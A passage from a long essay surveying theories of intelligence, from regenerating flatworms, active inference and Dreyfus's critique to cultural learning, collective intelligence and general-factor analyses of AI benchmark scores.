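The biologist Michael Levin keeps the idea that intelligence means achieving goals, but applies it to much simpler living things. He draws on the psychologist William James, who thought the mark of intelligence is reaching the same end by different means. In 2012 Levin, Laura Vandenberg and Dany Adams reported on tadpoles whose eyes, jaws and nostrils were in the wrong places. As the tadpoles became frogs, these organs moved along unusual paths, and most of the frogs ended up with largely normal faces. In later work from Levin's laboratory, flatworms in a barium solution lost their heads, then grew new ones that tolerated barium, which their ancestors had probably never encountered.

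Levin describes the cells as finding their way through a space of possible body shapes, much as an animal finds its way through a field. He compares agents partly by the size of the goals they can pursue. A single cell manages its own chemistry, while a group of cells can build a face. The realist can then ask which obstacles very different systems can get around, though the answers don't give a single score.

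Levin also risks stretching the word until it covers everything, since even a thermostat has a goal in his sense. Yudkowsky's test for attributing goals helps avoid this. Attributing a goal to a soap bubble adds nothing, because surface tension already predicts that it will become round. But the hypothesis that a tadpole's cells correct towards a normal face predicts the outcome from starting positions that nobody has tried. It doesn't explain how chemical and electrical signals produce the correction, and a complete explanation might make talk of goals unnecessary.

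### A Bayesian theory of bodies

Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, is both embodied and Bayesian. It holds that living things act and perceive so as to keep down a quantity called free energy:

F = D(q(s), p(s | o)) − ln p(o)

Here o is what the organism senses, s is the hidden state of the world, and q(s) is what the organism believes about that state. D measures how far those beliefs are from the ones Bayes' theorem would give. The last term, −ln p(o), is the surprise, which is larger for sensations the organism considers improbable. An organism can therefore reduce free energy by changing its beliefs, or by acting so that it senses what it expects.

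Suppose an animal's model gives a 90% probability to feeling warm and 10% to feeling cold. The surprise is about 0.1 if it feels warm and 2.3 if it feels cold, so it has a reason to move into the sun. The expectation of warmth therefore functions as a desire for warmth. When the theory is extended to planning, the animal also favours actions likely to resolve uncertainty, such as looking around before crossing open ground.

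Active inference blurs the rationalists' division between prediction and steering, because it represents preferences as probabilities. Critics ask why an animal that avoids surprise doesn't stay in a dark room. Friston and his colleagues answer that animals expect to eat and explore, so starving in the dark would be very surprising. This is reasonable, but it lets a theorist explain almost any behaviour by choosing suitable expectations, just as a suitable utility function can fit any behaviour. Still, active inference shows that a theory can account for the body's role in intelligence and still use Bayes' theorem.

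### What Dreyfus predicted

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the chess program Simon had helped to write had lost to a ten-year-old novice. Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities by how far a digital computer could handle them. He expected success with rote association and simple formal systems such as draughts, but only limited success with chess and Go. He thought that riddles, translation of ordinary language and recognition of varied patterns were out of reach, and that the limit of what computers could do was near.

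His example was betting on horses. A program could bet well using each horse's age, jockey and record, but some other fact might decide the race, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. This is a version of the frame problem, since no program could check every such fact.

Dreyfus was right to doubt Simon's ten-year forecast, but he underestimated what digital computers could do. They now play chess and Go better than any person, translate ordinary prose, solve many riddles and recognize faces in poor photographs. The AI researcher Seymour Papert complained in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none could work. Papert has turned out to be right about most of the items on Dreyfus's list.

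However, the successful programs mostly work in a way that fits Dreyfus's account of skill. Engineers built programs that recognize faces by training neural networks on examples, not by writing down rules. Dreyfus and Dreyfus contrasted this approach in 1988 with the older one based on logic and problem solving. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to choose chess moves without looking ahead, and it reached grandmaster level in fast online games. But its training did involve calculation, because it learned from positions that Stockfish had evaluated by searching ahead.

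By 2002 Dreyfus thought neural networks were a promising model of learning, but he expected them to have trouble without bodies. Any two things are alike in countless ways, and he thought people notice the same similarities because they share a brain structure and a way of moving about, and find similar things satisfying. He thought a network without these would generalize in alien ways and look "hopelessly stupid" to us.

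This was partly right. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed image-recognition networks pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always called it a cat, but the networks often called it an elephant. In 2023, though, a much larger Google network trained on billions of images identified such pictures by shape 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. More data had removed most of the difference, even though the network had no body.

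### Words without experience

Language models may acquire human ways of grouping things indirectly, because people with bodies wrote the text they are trained on. Those people's choice of words reflects what they found similar, dangerous or easy to pick up. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that models trained only on text arrange colour names in a pattern that partly matches how people see colours.

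Language models match people less well on things people know through their bodies. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with those of several language models, all now old. The models' ratings were close to people's for abstract qualities such as how positive a word is, less close for sight and smell, and least close for actions of the hands, feet or mouth. Models also trained on images did better on the visual questions. Bodily experience therefore seems to add some information that is scarce in text, but pictures can supply part of it.

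In September 2026 the science magazine Undark published interviews with five experts about whether AI can ever match human intelligence. Downes (2026), in *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?*, reports that they mostly consider machine and human intelligence fundamentally different. One of them, the linguist Emily Bender, says the difference lies in how people attach meaning to words. Downes objects that the experts don't explain what produces the difference, and suspects that nobody knows how people attach meaning to words. He thinks the two kinds of intelligence are fundamentally the same.

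Bender and Alexander Koller had made a fuller argument in 2020. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. It has never seen what the words refer to, so when an islander asks how to fend off a bear with some sticks, it can't give useful advice. Bender and Koller put the question to GPT-2, an early language model, and got nonsense. Later models give sensible advice about bears, which refutes any claim that a system trained on text can't answer such questions. Bender can still say that the system doesn't mean anything by its answer, but that implies nothing about what AI will be able to do.

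Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also argues that the term "artificial intelligence" doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies. If so, people should ask what a particular system does, much as the pluralists recommend.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives more weight to what AI systems have achieved. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* lists gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and better weather forecasts among the successes of large AI systems, but warns that a system can appear to understand language without understanding it as people do. In a 2021 paper, Mitchell had called it a fallacy to assume that intelligence is all in the brain. The medals show that a system can do difficult mathematics without a human body, but not that it thinks about mathematics as people do.

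### What robots still find hard

Robots can use knowledge learned from text and pictures on the web, which is evidence that general knowledge doesn't require a body. In 2023 Google DeepMind tested RT-2, a system that learned from web data as well as from robots' movements. It succeeded in 62% of unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for an earlier system without the web training. When asked for something that could serve as a hammer, it applied what it had learned from the web and picked up a rock.

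Driving, which Dreyfus used to illustrate expertise, is another success. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that its cars had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than expected for human drivers on the same kinds of roads. The company was evaluating its own product, and its cars drive in areas it has mapped in detail. The cars have wheels, cameras and other sensors, so they are embodied in Brooks's sense, but they don't have to keep themselves alive, as the organisms enactivists describe do.

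Robots are much further behind at handling objects. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, simulated robots attempted 50 household tasks, and the winning system scored only 26%, even with credit for partly finished work. Robots that can fold laundry or make coffee usually need a lot of practice at those particular tasks. The contrast with Olympiad mathematics fits the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation in the 1980s that it is easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than to make them match one-year-olds at perceiving and moving.

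Moravec's explanation was that evolution has been improving movement for hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning only briefly. A simpler explanation is that people have filled the internet with text but recorded very little about the forces in their fingers. Brooks argued in 2025 that this is why humanoid robots won't become dexterous by watching videos of people at work. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and a video records none of what they sense. If the problem is only a shortage of examples, robots should improve steadily as companies film more people doing chores, but if Brooks is right, more videos won't be enough until robots have a much better sense of touch.

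## How much of intelligence belongs to groups and cultures?

A robot that learns from videos of people doing chores copies methods that other people worked out. Children do this too, and some anthropologists and psychologists think such copying explains more of human success than individual cleverness does. The rationalist definitions describe a single agent. If much of human intelligence belongs to groups, anyone who studies only single agents will miss it.

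### Know-how that nobody understands

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people can live almost anywhere because they inherit techniques that no individual could invent in a lifetime. Each generation copies its more successful members and keeps some of the changes that happen to work. People can do this without knowing why a technique works.

His best-known example is bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the rest for two more days before baking it. The work takes about a quarter of a woman's day. Boiling alone removes the bitterness and prevents immediate illness, but it can leave enough cyanide to damage the thyroid and nerves over several years. Portuguese traders took manioc to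 Africa without the Amazonian methods, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem in parts of the continent.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that the extra steps matter. She tries the shortcut, and nobody falls ill for months. If she thinks that skipping steps that matter would cause visible illness this soon only 5% of the time, Bayes' theorem lowers her probability to 49%. If she has never thought of slow poisoning, she might expect illness 95% of the time, and her probability falls to 5%. She applies the theorem correctly in both cases, but in the second she would do better to copy her mother. As with Vulcan, the problem is a missing hypothesis, and here following tradition protects people who haven't thought of it.

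A 2019 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues supports Henrich. People in chains of five adjusted weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster, and each could see the previous person's last attempts. The wheels got faster along each chain, but the later participants understood the physics no better than the first. But traditional experts often understand part of what they do. In 2021 Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood found that Hadza bowmakers in Tanzania knew some, but not all, of the mechanics that make a good bow.

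Henrich had published a mathematical model of this process in 2004. Everyone in a generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better by luck, and a larger group gets more lucky copies. The average skill changes each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how much the copies vary. If α is 7 and β is 1 (these numbers are invented), a group of 100 loses 1.8 units of skill per generation, while a group of 1,000 gains 0.5. The individuals in the two groups are equally clever.

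Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians seem to have lost bone tools and given up fishing after rising seas cut them off from Australia. Archaeologists dispute this explanation, and in 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that the evidence doesn't show a general link between population size and cultural complexity. The model still shows how a group's abilities could improve or decline while its members' brains stay the same.

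### Young children and apes

If people depend this much on copying, they should be unusually good at it from an early age. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, and the social ones involved copying, communicating and working out what someone sees or wants. If people simply had more general intelligence than other apes, the children should have had a similar lead in both. These are the overall scores and some of the individual tasks:

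| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Following a reward whose location changes | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Pointing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

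The children's lead in the social tasks depends heavily on the copying task, which had only three trials but counted for a third of the social score. Without it, the children would average about 69% and the chimpanzees about 49%, which is still a clear lead but about half the size.

The children also did better at three of the four tasks about causes, so Herrmann and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that people may be especially good at understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. The researchers chose children too young for school in order to see which skills come first. They think children then use their social skills to acquire the rest. Moll and Tomasello (2007) similarly argue that children develop uniquely powerful ways of representing the world by taking part in cooperative activities. But a general ability that matures after the age of two and a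 half could produce the same scores.

Social skill alone is not enough to produce human culture. Herrmann and colleagues point out that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones, yet have not built up anything like human technology. Cultural learning probably also requires memory, fine control of the hands and some understanding of causes.

### Do groups have a general intelligence?

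Some psychologists have also looked for intelligence in groups, using the method Spearman used to find the g factor in individuals. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, tested 699 people in two studies. In the first, 40 groups of three solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed a text together. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others, with an average correlation of 0.28 between tasks. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, and the next factor for 18%. In the second study, of 152 groups with two to five members, the figures were 44% and 20%.

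The 43% is less impressive than it sounds, because the largest factor would account for at least 20% of the variance even if the five tasks were completely unrelated. If every pair of tasks correlated at 0.28, it would account for (1 + 4 × 0.28) / 5, or 42%. So the factor mostly reflects the modest average correlation.

The more surprising claim was that individual intelligence mattered little. Groups' scores on the factor correlated at 0.52 with how well they later played draughts against a computer, while their members' average IQ correlated at only 0.18. In the second study, where groups designed and built a model house, the correlations were much closer, at 0.28 for the factor and 0.18 for average IQ. Across both studies, groups scored higher on the factor when their members were better at reading emotions in photographs of people's eyes (0.26), took more equal turns in conversation (0.41),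 and included more women (0.23). The last result seems to come mostly from women's higher scores on the eyes test. But *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* warns that many people score near the top of that test, so it may not distinguish well between them.

In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Crede and Howardson (2017) reanalysed six samples, 487 groups in total, and found that the general factor explained little of the variation in many tasks. In the first 2010 study, for instance, it explained about 53% of the variation in visual puzzles but only 10% in brainstorming. They also suspected that some groups weren't trying. A group that doesn't try does badly at everything, which makes scores correlate across tasks even if no general ability exists. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that the data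 don't support this explanation, but they agreed that the measures need improving.

Evidence from other laboratories is weaker. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) combined eight samples and found that the group factor correlated at 0.26 with performance on later tasks, or about 7% of the variation. Average IQ correlated at 0.06 in the samples that measured it, although three earlier reviews of group performance had put that correlation at about 0.28. Woolley and her co-authors had reproduced the group factor in all their attempts, but every independent attempt had failed at least partly. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta, who ran three of the independent studies, found a general factor but attributed it to the members' intelligence. *High-performing teams* reports that they found average IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups.

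The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How well members worked together was about twice as important as their individual skill in predicting a group's score. Woolley and Thomas Malone co-wrote both this paper and the original study, so it does not show whether independent teams can reproduce the result. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025), a more recent analysis of the same number of studies, people and groups, favours a hierarchy with three factors, apparently collective memory, attention and reasoning.

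These studies are good evidence that a group's way of working affects its results. They are less useful to critics who reject ranking minds on one scale, because the researchers propose a similar scale for groups. The studies also provide little evidence about institutions such as science, which preserve knowledge for centuries, because they tested groups of strangers in a laboratory.

### AI as a cultural technology

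*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) applies the cultural view to AI. It argues that people should compare large models with writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies rather than with intelligent agents. The economist Friedrich Hayek pointed out that a price condenses a vast amount of information that no single person has. A baker who sees the price of flour rise can use less of it without knowing that a harvest has failed. Similarly, a language model condenses an enormous body of human writing into a form that people can use. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is indirectly learning from thousands of earlier applicants.

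On this view, models pass on what people have discovered but lack the abilities that make discovery possible. People can investigate a changing world, revise their picture of it and set new goals. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could someday do this too, but deny that making current designs larger would be enough. Shalizi (2025), one of the four, calls language models a new form of information retrieval rather than minds. *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay, repeats that seeing large models as developing into self-motivated agents is a category error.

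The comparison explains where much of a model's knowledge comes from, but it doesn't rule out that the model is also an agent. Children are agents, and they also get most of their knowledge from other people. The claim that models only transmit information has also become less plausible. Developers now reward models for correct answers as well as training them to imitate text, and GPT-6 Astra could not have retrieved its solutions to Erdős's problems, because nobody had solved them before.

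A related criticism is that models have learned from only part of human culture. Abundant Intelligences is an international, Indigenous-led research programme directed by Jason Edward Lewis in Canada and Hēmi Whaanga in New Zealand. Lewis, Whaanga and Ceyda Yolgörmez argue that AI research rests on a narrow Western idea of intelligence. They want to design AI with Indigenous communities, starting from knowledge systems that emphasize relationships between people, other living things and places. This changes what counts as success. An engineer might judge a fishing forecast by how many fish it helps people catch, while a community might also ask whether it helps them look after the river and teach their children about it.

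The programme is mainly a proposal for research and design, so it doesn't yet show that such systems would be more capable. A rationalist could also include the river in an agent's goals, but someone would first have to know about those relationships, and much of this knowledge never reaches the training data. An article in The Conversation reports that about 80% of online content is in ten languages, although people speak more than 7,000. Techniques taught by demonstration, like the treatment of manioc, are especially easy to miss.

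### Exploring and caring

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, another of the four, doubts that general intelligence exists. She distinguishes between using what one knows to reach a goal, exploring to learn how the world works, and caring for others. These can conflict, since a child who explores freely often does worse at the immediate task. In 2022 Emily Liquin and Gopnik gave children and adults a game in which some blocks won stars and others lost them. Many adults avoided any block that looked risky and never learned the real rule. Children tried more blocks and lost more stars, but learned more.

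Expected utility theory can explain at least some exploration. Suppose a new block has a 40% chance of being good, in which case it wins 1 star per use, and a 60% chance of being bad, in which case it loses 1. Using it once has an expected value of −0.2 stars. But a player with ten turns can try it and stop if it is bad, which has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1, or 3.4 stars. An agent that plans far enough ahead therefore explores to reach its goal. Gopnik's point is stronger when the explorer doesn't yet know how the knowledge will be used, as is usual in childhood.

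Care fits the theory less easily. Gopnik thinks good parents give children what they want and also help them develop their own goals, which may differ from the parents'. A utility function could give weight to the child's future goals, but the parent cannot list them in advance. Caring well takes knowledge and judgement, so it includes a kind of intelligence that tests of goal pursuit can miss. It also requires a willingness to put someone else first, which is a matter of values.

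### The chimpanzee argument

In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human brains have something special. They point out that people walk on the moon and write novels, and that people have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry in the last thirty years while chimpanzees have won none. They conclude that "intelligence" names a real phenomenon, even if nobody can define it precisely yet.

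Henrich could reply that the comparison mixes the effects of brains and cultural inheritance. People 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours, and they had no chemistry. A fairer test would raise a chimpanzee like a human child. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee, Gua, and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son, Donald. Gua learned to obey many spoken requests but never spoke, while Donald began to copy her food calls. One chimpanzee is weak evidence, but later attempts to raise chimpanzees like children also failed to produce anything like an educated human adult.

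So culture depends on a capacity that people have and chimpanzees lack, and Yudkowsky and Soares are right that this capacity needs an explanation. But the Nobel Prizes do not show what it is. If it is mainly an ability to learn from others, the gap between people and chimpanzees is weak evidence of how much a lone machine could improve by redesigning its own reasoning. This offers little reassurance to anyone worried about AI, since a machine could also surpass people at learning from others.

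### Machines that form societies

James Evans, one of the four researchers who compared models with libraries and markets, also wrote *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) with Bratton and Agüera y Arcas. They expect that explosion to come through societies of people and machines, not through one giant mind. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of organizing people. Language let knowledge build up across generations, and writing and law let institutions outlast their members. A Sumerian scribe could record grain without understanding what the accounts did for the whole economy. An AI agent can now copy itself, give each copy part of a task and combine the results, which contradicts the claim in The Conversation that AI systems do not cooperate.

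They also report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce internal debates between different perspectives, although nobody trained them to, and that encouraging these debates improves accuracy. This supports the view that good reasoning resembles a conversation. But because all the perspectives come from one network, it also suggests that a single system can reproduce some of the benefits of a group.

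Evidence from existing AI societies is harder to interpret. Evans and colleagues mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an early glimpse of what might come. *Autoreflection* (2026) calls Moltbook a uniquely messy source and warns that some participants in one exchange could be people pretending to be AI.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes collective superintelligence, in which many smaller minds together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. He expects such a collective to be best at problems that its members can divide into parts. The cultural critics can't fault him for ignoring groups, but they can object that a collective's ability also depends on its institutions, so we can't judge how capable it is by counting processors or measuring one model's skill.

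### A million copies

Human groups benefit from differences between their members, which copies of one model may lack. Suppose each copy estimates some quantity, and the errors of any two copies correlate at ρ. If one estimate has an error variance of 1, the average of N estimates has a variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/N

If ρ is 0.5, the average of a million copies' guesses has a variance of about 0.5, no better than the average of guesses from two people whose errors are independent. This formula applies to pooling guesses. Copies that each check a different part of a long program can still do far more than one copy.

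Machines have a larger advantage in passing knowledge on. A person who learns from an expert usually misses something, but a computer can copy a trained model exactly. If copying were always exact, both α and β in Henrich's model would be zero, and skill would neither fall nor rise. If the machines also try variations on the best method without losing skill on average, α is zero but β is not. With a β of 1, a group of 1,000 would then gain about 7.5 units of skill per generation instead of 0.5. Machines could also complete a generation in hours.

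The cultural view therefore gives little reason to expect AI to stay below human ability. AI systems start with much of what people have written, and they can share what they learn more faithfully than people can. But Henrich's model assumes that learners can tell whose method is best. A program can quickly check a mathematical proof, but the shortcut for preparing manioc looked as good as the full method for years. A million copies of an AI would have had to wait for the same evidence unless they already understood the chemistry.

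## Do AI systems show one general ability or many?

Machines that share what they learn could become very capable, but people who predict that they will be "more intelligent than us" usually have in mind a single scale, on which AI starts out narrow, catches up with human beings, and goes on to superintelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject what they call the linear model, the assumption that one can rank all minds, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. However, AI systems that do well on one test usually do well on others, which seems to support the linear model.

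### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, a definition that rationalists could accept. The more kinds of goals and environments a system can handle, the more general its intelligence is. But nobody has a definitive list of goals and environments, or a neutral way to decide how much each one counts. Human abilities don't provide a neutral standard either. People can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of π in their heads, and most human plans would fail at once in the deep sea.

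Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer to ask how familiar an intelligence is. A system is outwardly familiar if it behaves as people do, and inwardly familiar if it also works the way they do. Dogs are more familiar to us than octopuses, and AI is the least familiar intelligence people have met so far. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to keep combining superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant systems" for AI that far surpasses people at some things and falls well short at others.

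One example is the image classifier, a program that labels pictures. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that no person notices, yet the program mislabels it. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that such programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. This finding weakens the argument, often made by critics, that the program understands nothing. People also fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that they lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that an AI system has the other abilities that usually go with such a score in people.

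This is good advice about how to interpret tests. The prediction that AI will keep its weak spots is less secure, because a system that works differently from people can still outperform them everywhere. Chess programs work very differently from people and beat them in every phase of the game. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also rely on Gardner's claim that human abilities correlate poorly, but most of the abilities did correlate when Visser tested Gardner's theory. They accept that a single number loses a lot of information only to the extent that the correlations are weak, so their argument depends partly on how strongly AI systems' abilities correlate.

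### Weights that reverse a ranking

Suppose two systems have these scores out of 100 (the numbers are invented):

| | Mathematics | Writing | Handling objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 60 | 20 |
| System B | 50 | 60 | 70 |

If the three tasks count equally, A averages 56.7 and B averages 60. If mathematics counts for 50%, writing for 30% and handling objects for 20%, A scores 67 and B scores 57. A leads by 40 points in mathematics and B leads by 50 in handling objects, so A comes first whenever mathematics has more than 1.25 times the weight of handling objects. No fact about A or B determines the right weights. A software company and a care home would choose different weights, and each could be right for its own purposes.

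A third system with scores of 95, 70 and 75 would rank above both A and B however the tasks were weighted. Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two systems only if each is better than the other at something, as with Einstein and Beethoven.

### The choice of reference machine

Legg and Hutter tried to avoid arbitrary weights by giving more weight to simpler environments, but how simple an environment is depends on the choice of reference computer. For pure prediction, this choice matters little in the long run, because changing the computer adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) found that agents that act have no such guarantee, since one early action can determine everything that follows.

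In one of their examples, an agent's first action leads either to full reward forever or to no reward forever. They choose a reference computer that gives this environment a weight of 0.999. An agent that happens to take the right first action then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, however well it would do elsewhere. Depending on the reference computer, AIXI can score close to the bottom of the scale, and any policy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, can score close to the top.

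AIXI can't always correct a bad initial belief. Suppose it starts out about 99% sure that it will never receive another reward if it does anything. It expects 0.2 of the maximum reward from doing nothing and at most about 0.01 from acting, so it does nothing. While it does nothing, it observes the same things whether or not the belief is true, so it never sees evidence against the belief and stays 99% sure of it.

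Leike and Hutter say that these reference computers should count as unnatural, and nobody would choose one by accident. But no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that an ordinary computer's programs be easy to translate into the new computer's language doesn't solve this, because someone still has to decide which computer is ordinary. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence scores depend on the choice of reference computer. This is a serious problem for the most ambitious attempt at neutral weights, but it doesn't show that reasonable choices would rank real systems very differently.

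### A common factor in test scores

Researchers have looked for a general factor in AI using the method Spearman applied to schoolboys, with models as the pupils and benchmarks (standard tests) as the exams. An early study of only 29 models, Ryan Burnell and colleagues' *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors, which the researchers interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so the three factors were far from independent.

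In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. The tests' average loading on this factor was 0.81, which implies a correlation of about 0.81 × 0.81, or 0.66, between two typical tests. This factor alone fitted the data poorly, so they added a smaller one for knowledge, reading and writing. They preferred to call the result general achievement rather than general intelligence, because the tests mostly reward what a model has already learned.

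Later studies found an even stronger factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that it accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40% to 60% typical of tests on people. Part of the 90% comes from mixing old and new models, since the old ones are worse at nearly everything. Krakauer therefore subtracted the score expected from each model's release date, and the factor still accounted for 77%. So even among models of a similar age, those that are better at one thing tend to be better at the rest.

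Krakauer nevertheless argues that the factor is weakening. On four of the benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. The second group contains only four models, so this is only weak evidence.

He also sees signs of hidden specialization. After he removed the general factor from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of this follows mathematically from removing the factor. All five tests contribute almost equally to it, so removing it leaves each model with scores that add up to nearly zero, and the average correlation among five such scores has to be about −1/4. The positive correlations that remained between some pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics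 still correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing short programs.

### How much one number predicts

Epoch AI publishes the best-known single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. They estimate C at 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 1.77 and a slope of 2, GPT-4o should score 50% and GPT-5 about 85%. The formula makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests together. The published index uses a more convenient scale,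 on which GPT-5 has 150, and Epoch AI now calculates it from 41 benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores. On average, it accounted for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25. These figures probably overstate the index's accuracy, because it seems to have been tested on the same scores used to build it.

The researchers also compared the index with time horizons estimated by METR, an organization that tests AI on long tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. A single number therefore carries a lot of information about today's models.

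The index's errors also follow a pattern. Claude models did better than it predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the main dimensions in the scores without assuming that there is only one. The first dimension accounts for about half the variation, and every benchmark contributes to it positively. The second is so much smaller that it is hard to distinguish from chance. Models score high on it if they are good at using computers and carrying out long tasks but comparatively weak at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest scorers are all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness", and GPT-5 scores lowest.

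These results give a rough idea of how often changing the weights would reverse a real ranking. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. If abilities follow a normal curve, two benchmarks with that correlation put about three in four pairs of models in the same order. Whole collections of tests agree more closely. *Messier* (2026) ranks 74 models using a separate collection of results from AI agents, and its ranking correlates at 0.84 with Epoch's, or agreement on roughly four pairs in five. In both cases, agreement would be lower for models released close together. The choice of tests therefore rarely matters when comparing an old model with a new one, but it can easily decide which of two current rivals ranks higher. It matters most for unusual systems, since Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model can get a low score despite being very capable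 in its own field.

### Why a common factor need not be one ability

Epoch AI describes two explanations for the first dimension. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything, so improving that ability improves the model at every task. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

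Test scores look much the same whether AI systems have one general ability or many separate ones. Suppose there are ten abilities, and training a model in one does nothing for the other nine. Each depends on the developer's total budget and on luck. If budgets cause four times as much variance as luck, any two abilities correlate at 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. A single factor then accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.8)/10, or 82%, of the variation in the ten scores.

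Real models have more in common than money. Krakauer points out that developers train them on overlapping text from the internet, that most share the same basic design, and that companies work to raise scores on well-known benchmarks. People who write new benchmarks also know what existing models can do. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its strong general factor partly as a defect of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. Spearman's schoolboys also shared teachers, but they weren't repeatedly redesigned to score higher on existing tests.

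Training a model in one ability and checking what else improves would help show whether AI systems have one general ability or many separate ones. Epoch AI finds some evidence for each. Early language models trained only to predict web text overtook specialized programs at many language tasks, which suggests a general ability. On the other hand, Anthropic's heavy investment in programming did not make Claude outstanding at advanced mathematics, and developers pay for specialized training data in many fields. Epoch AI considers the evidence from Claude weak. It adds that even if the abilities are separate, developers could keep raising every score for as long as they could afford to. The two explanations differ most in what they predict for tasks that nobody trains models to do.

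### Learning new skills

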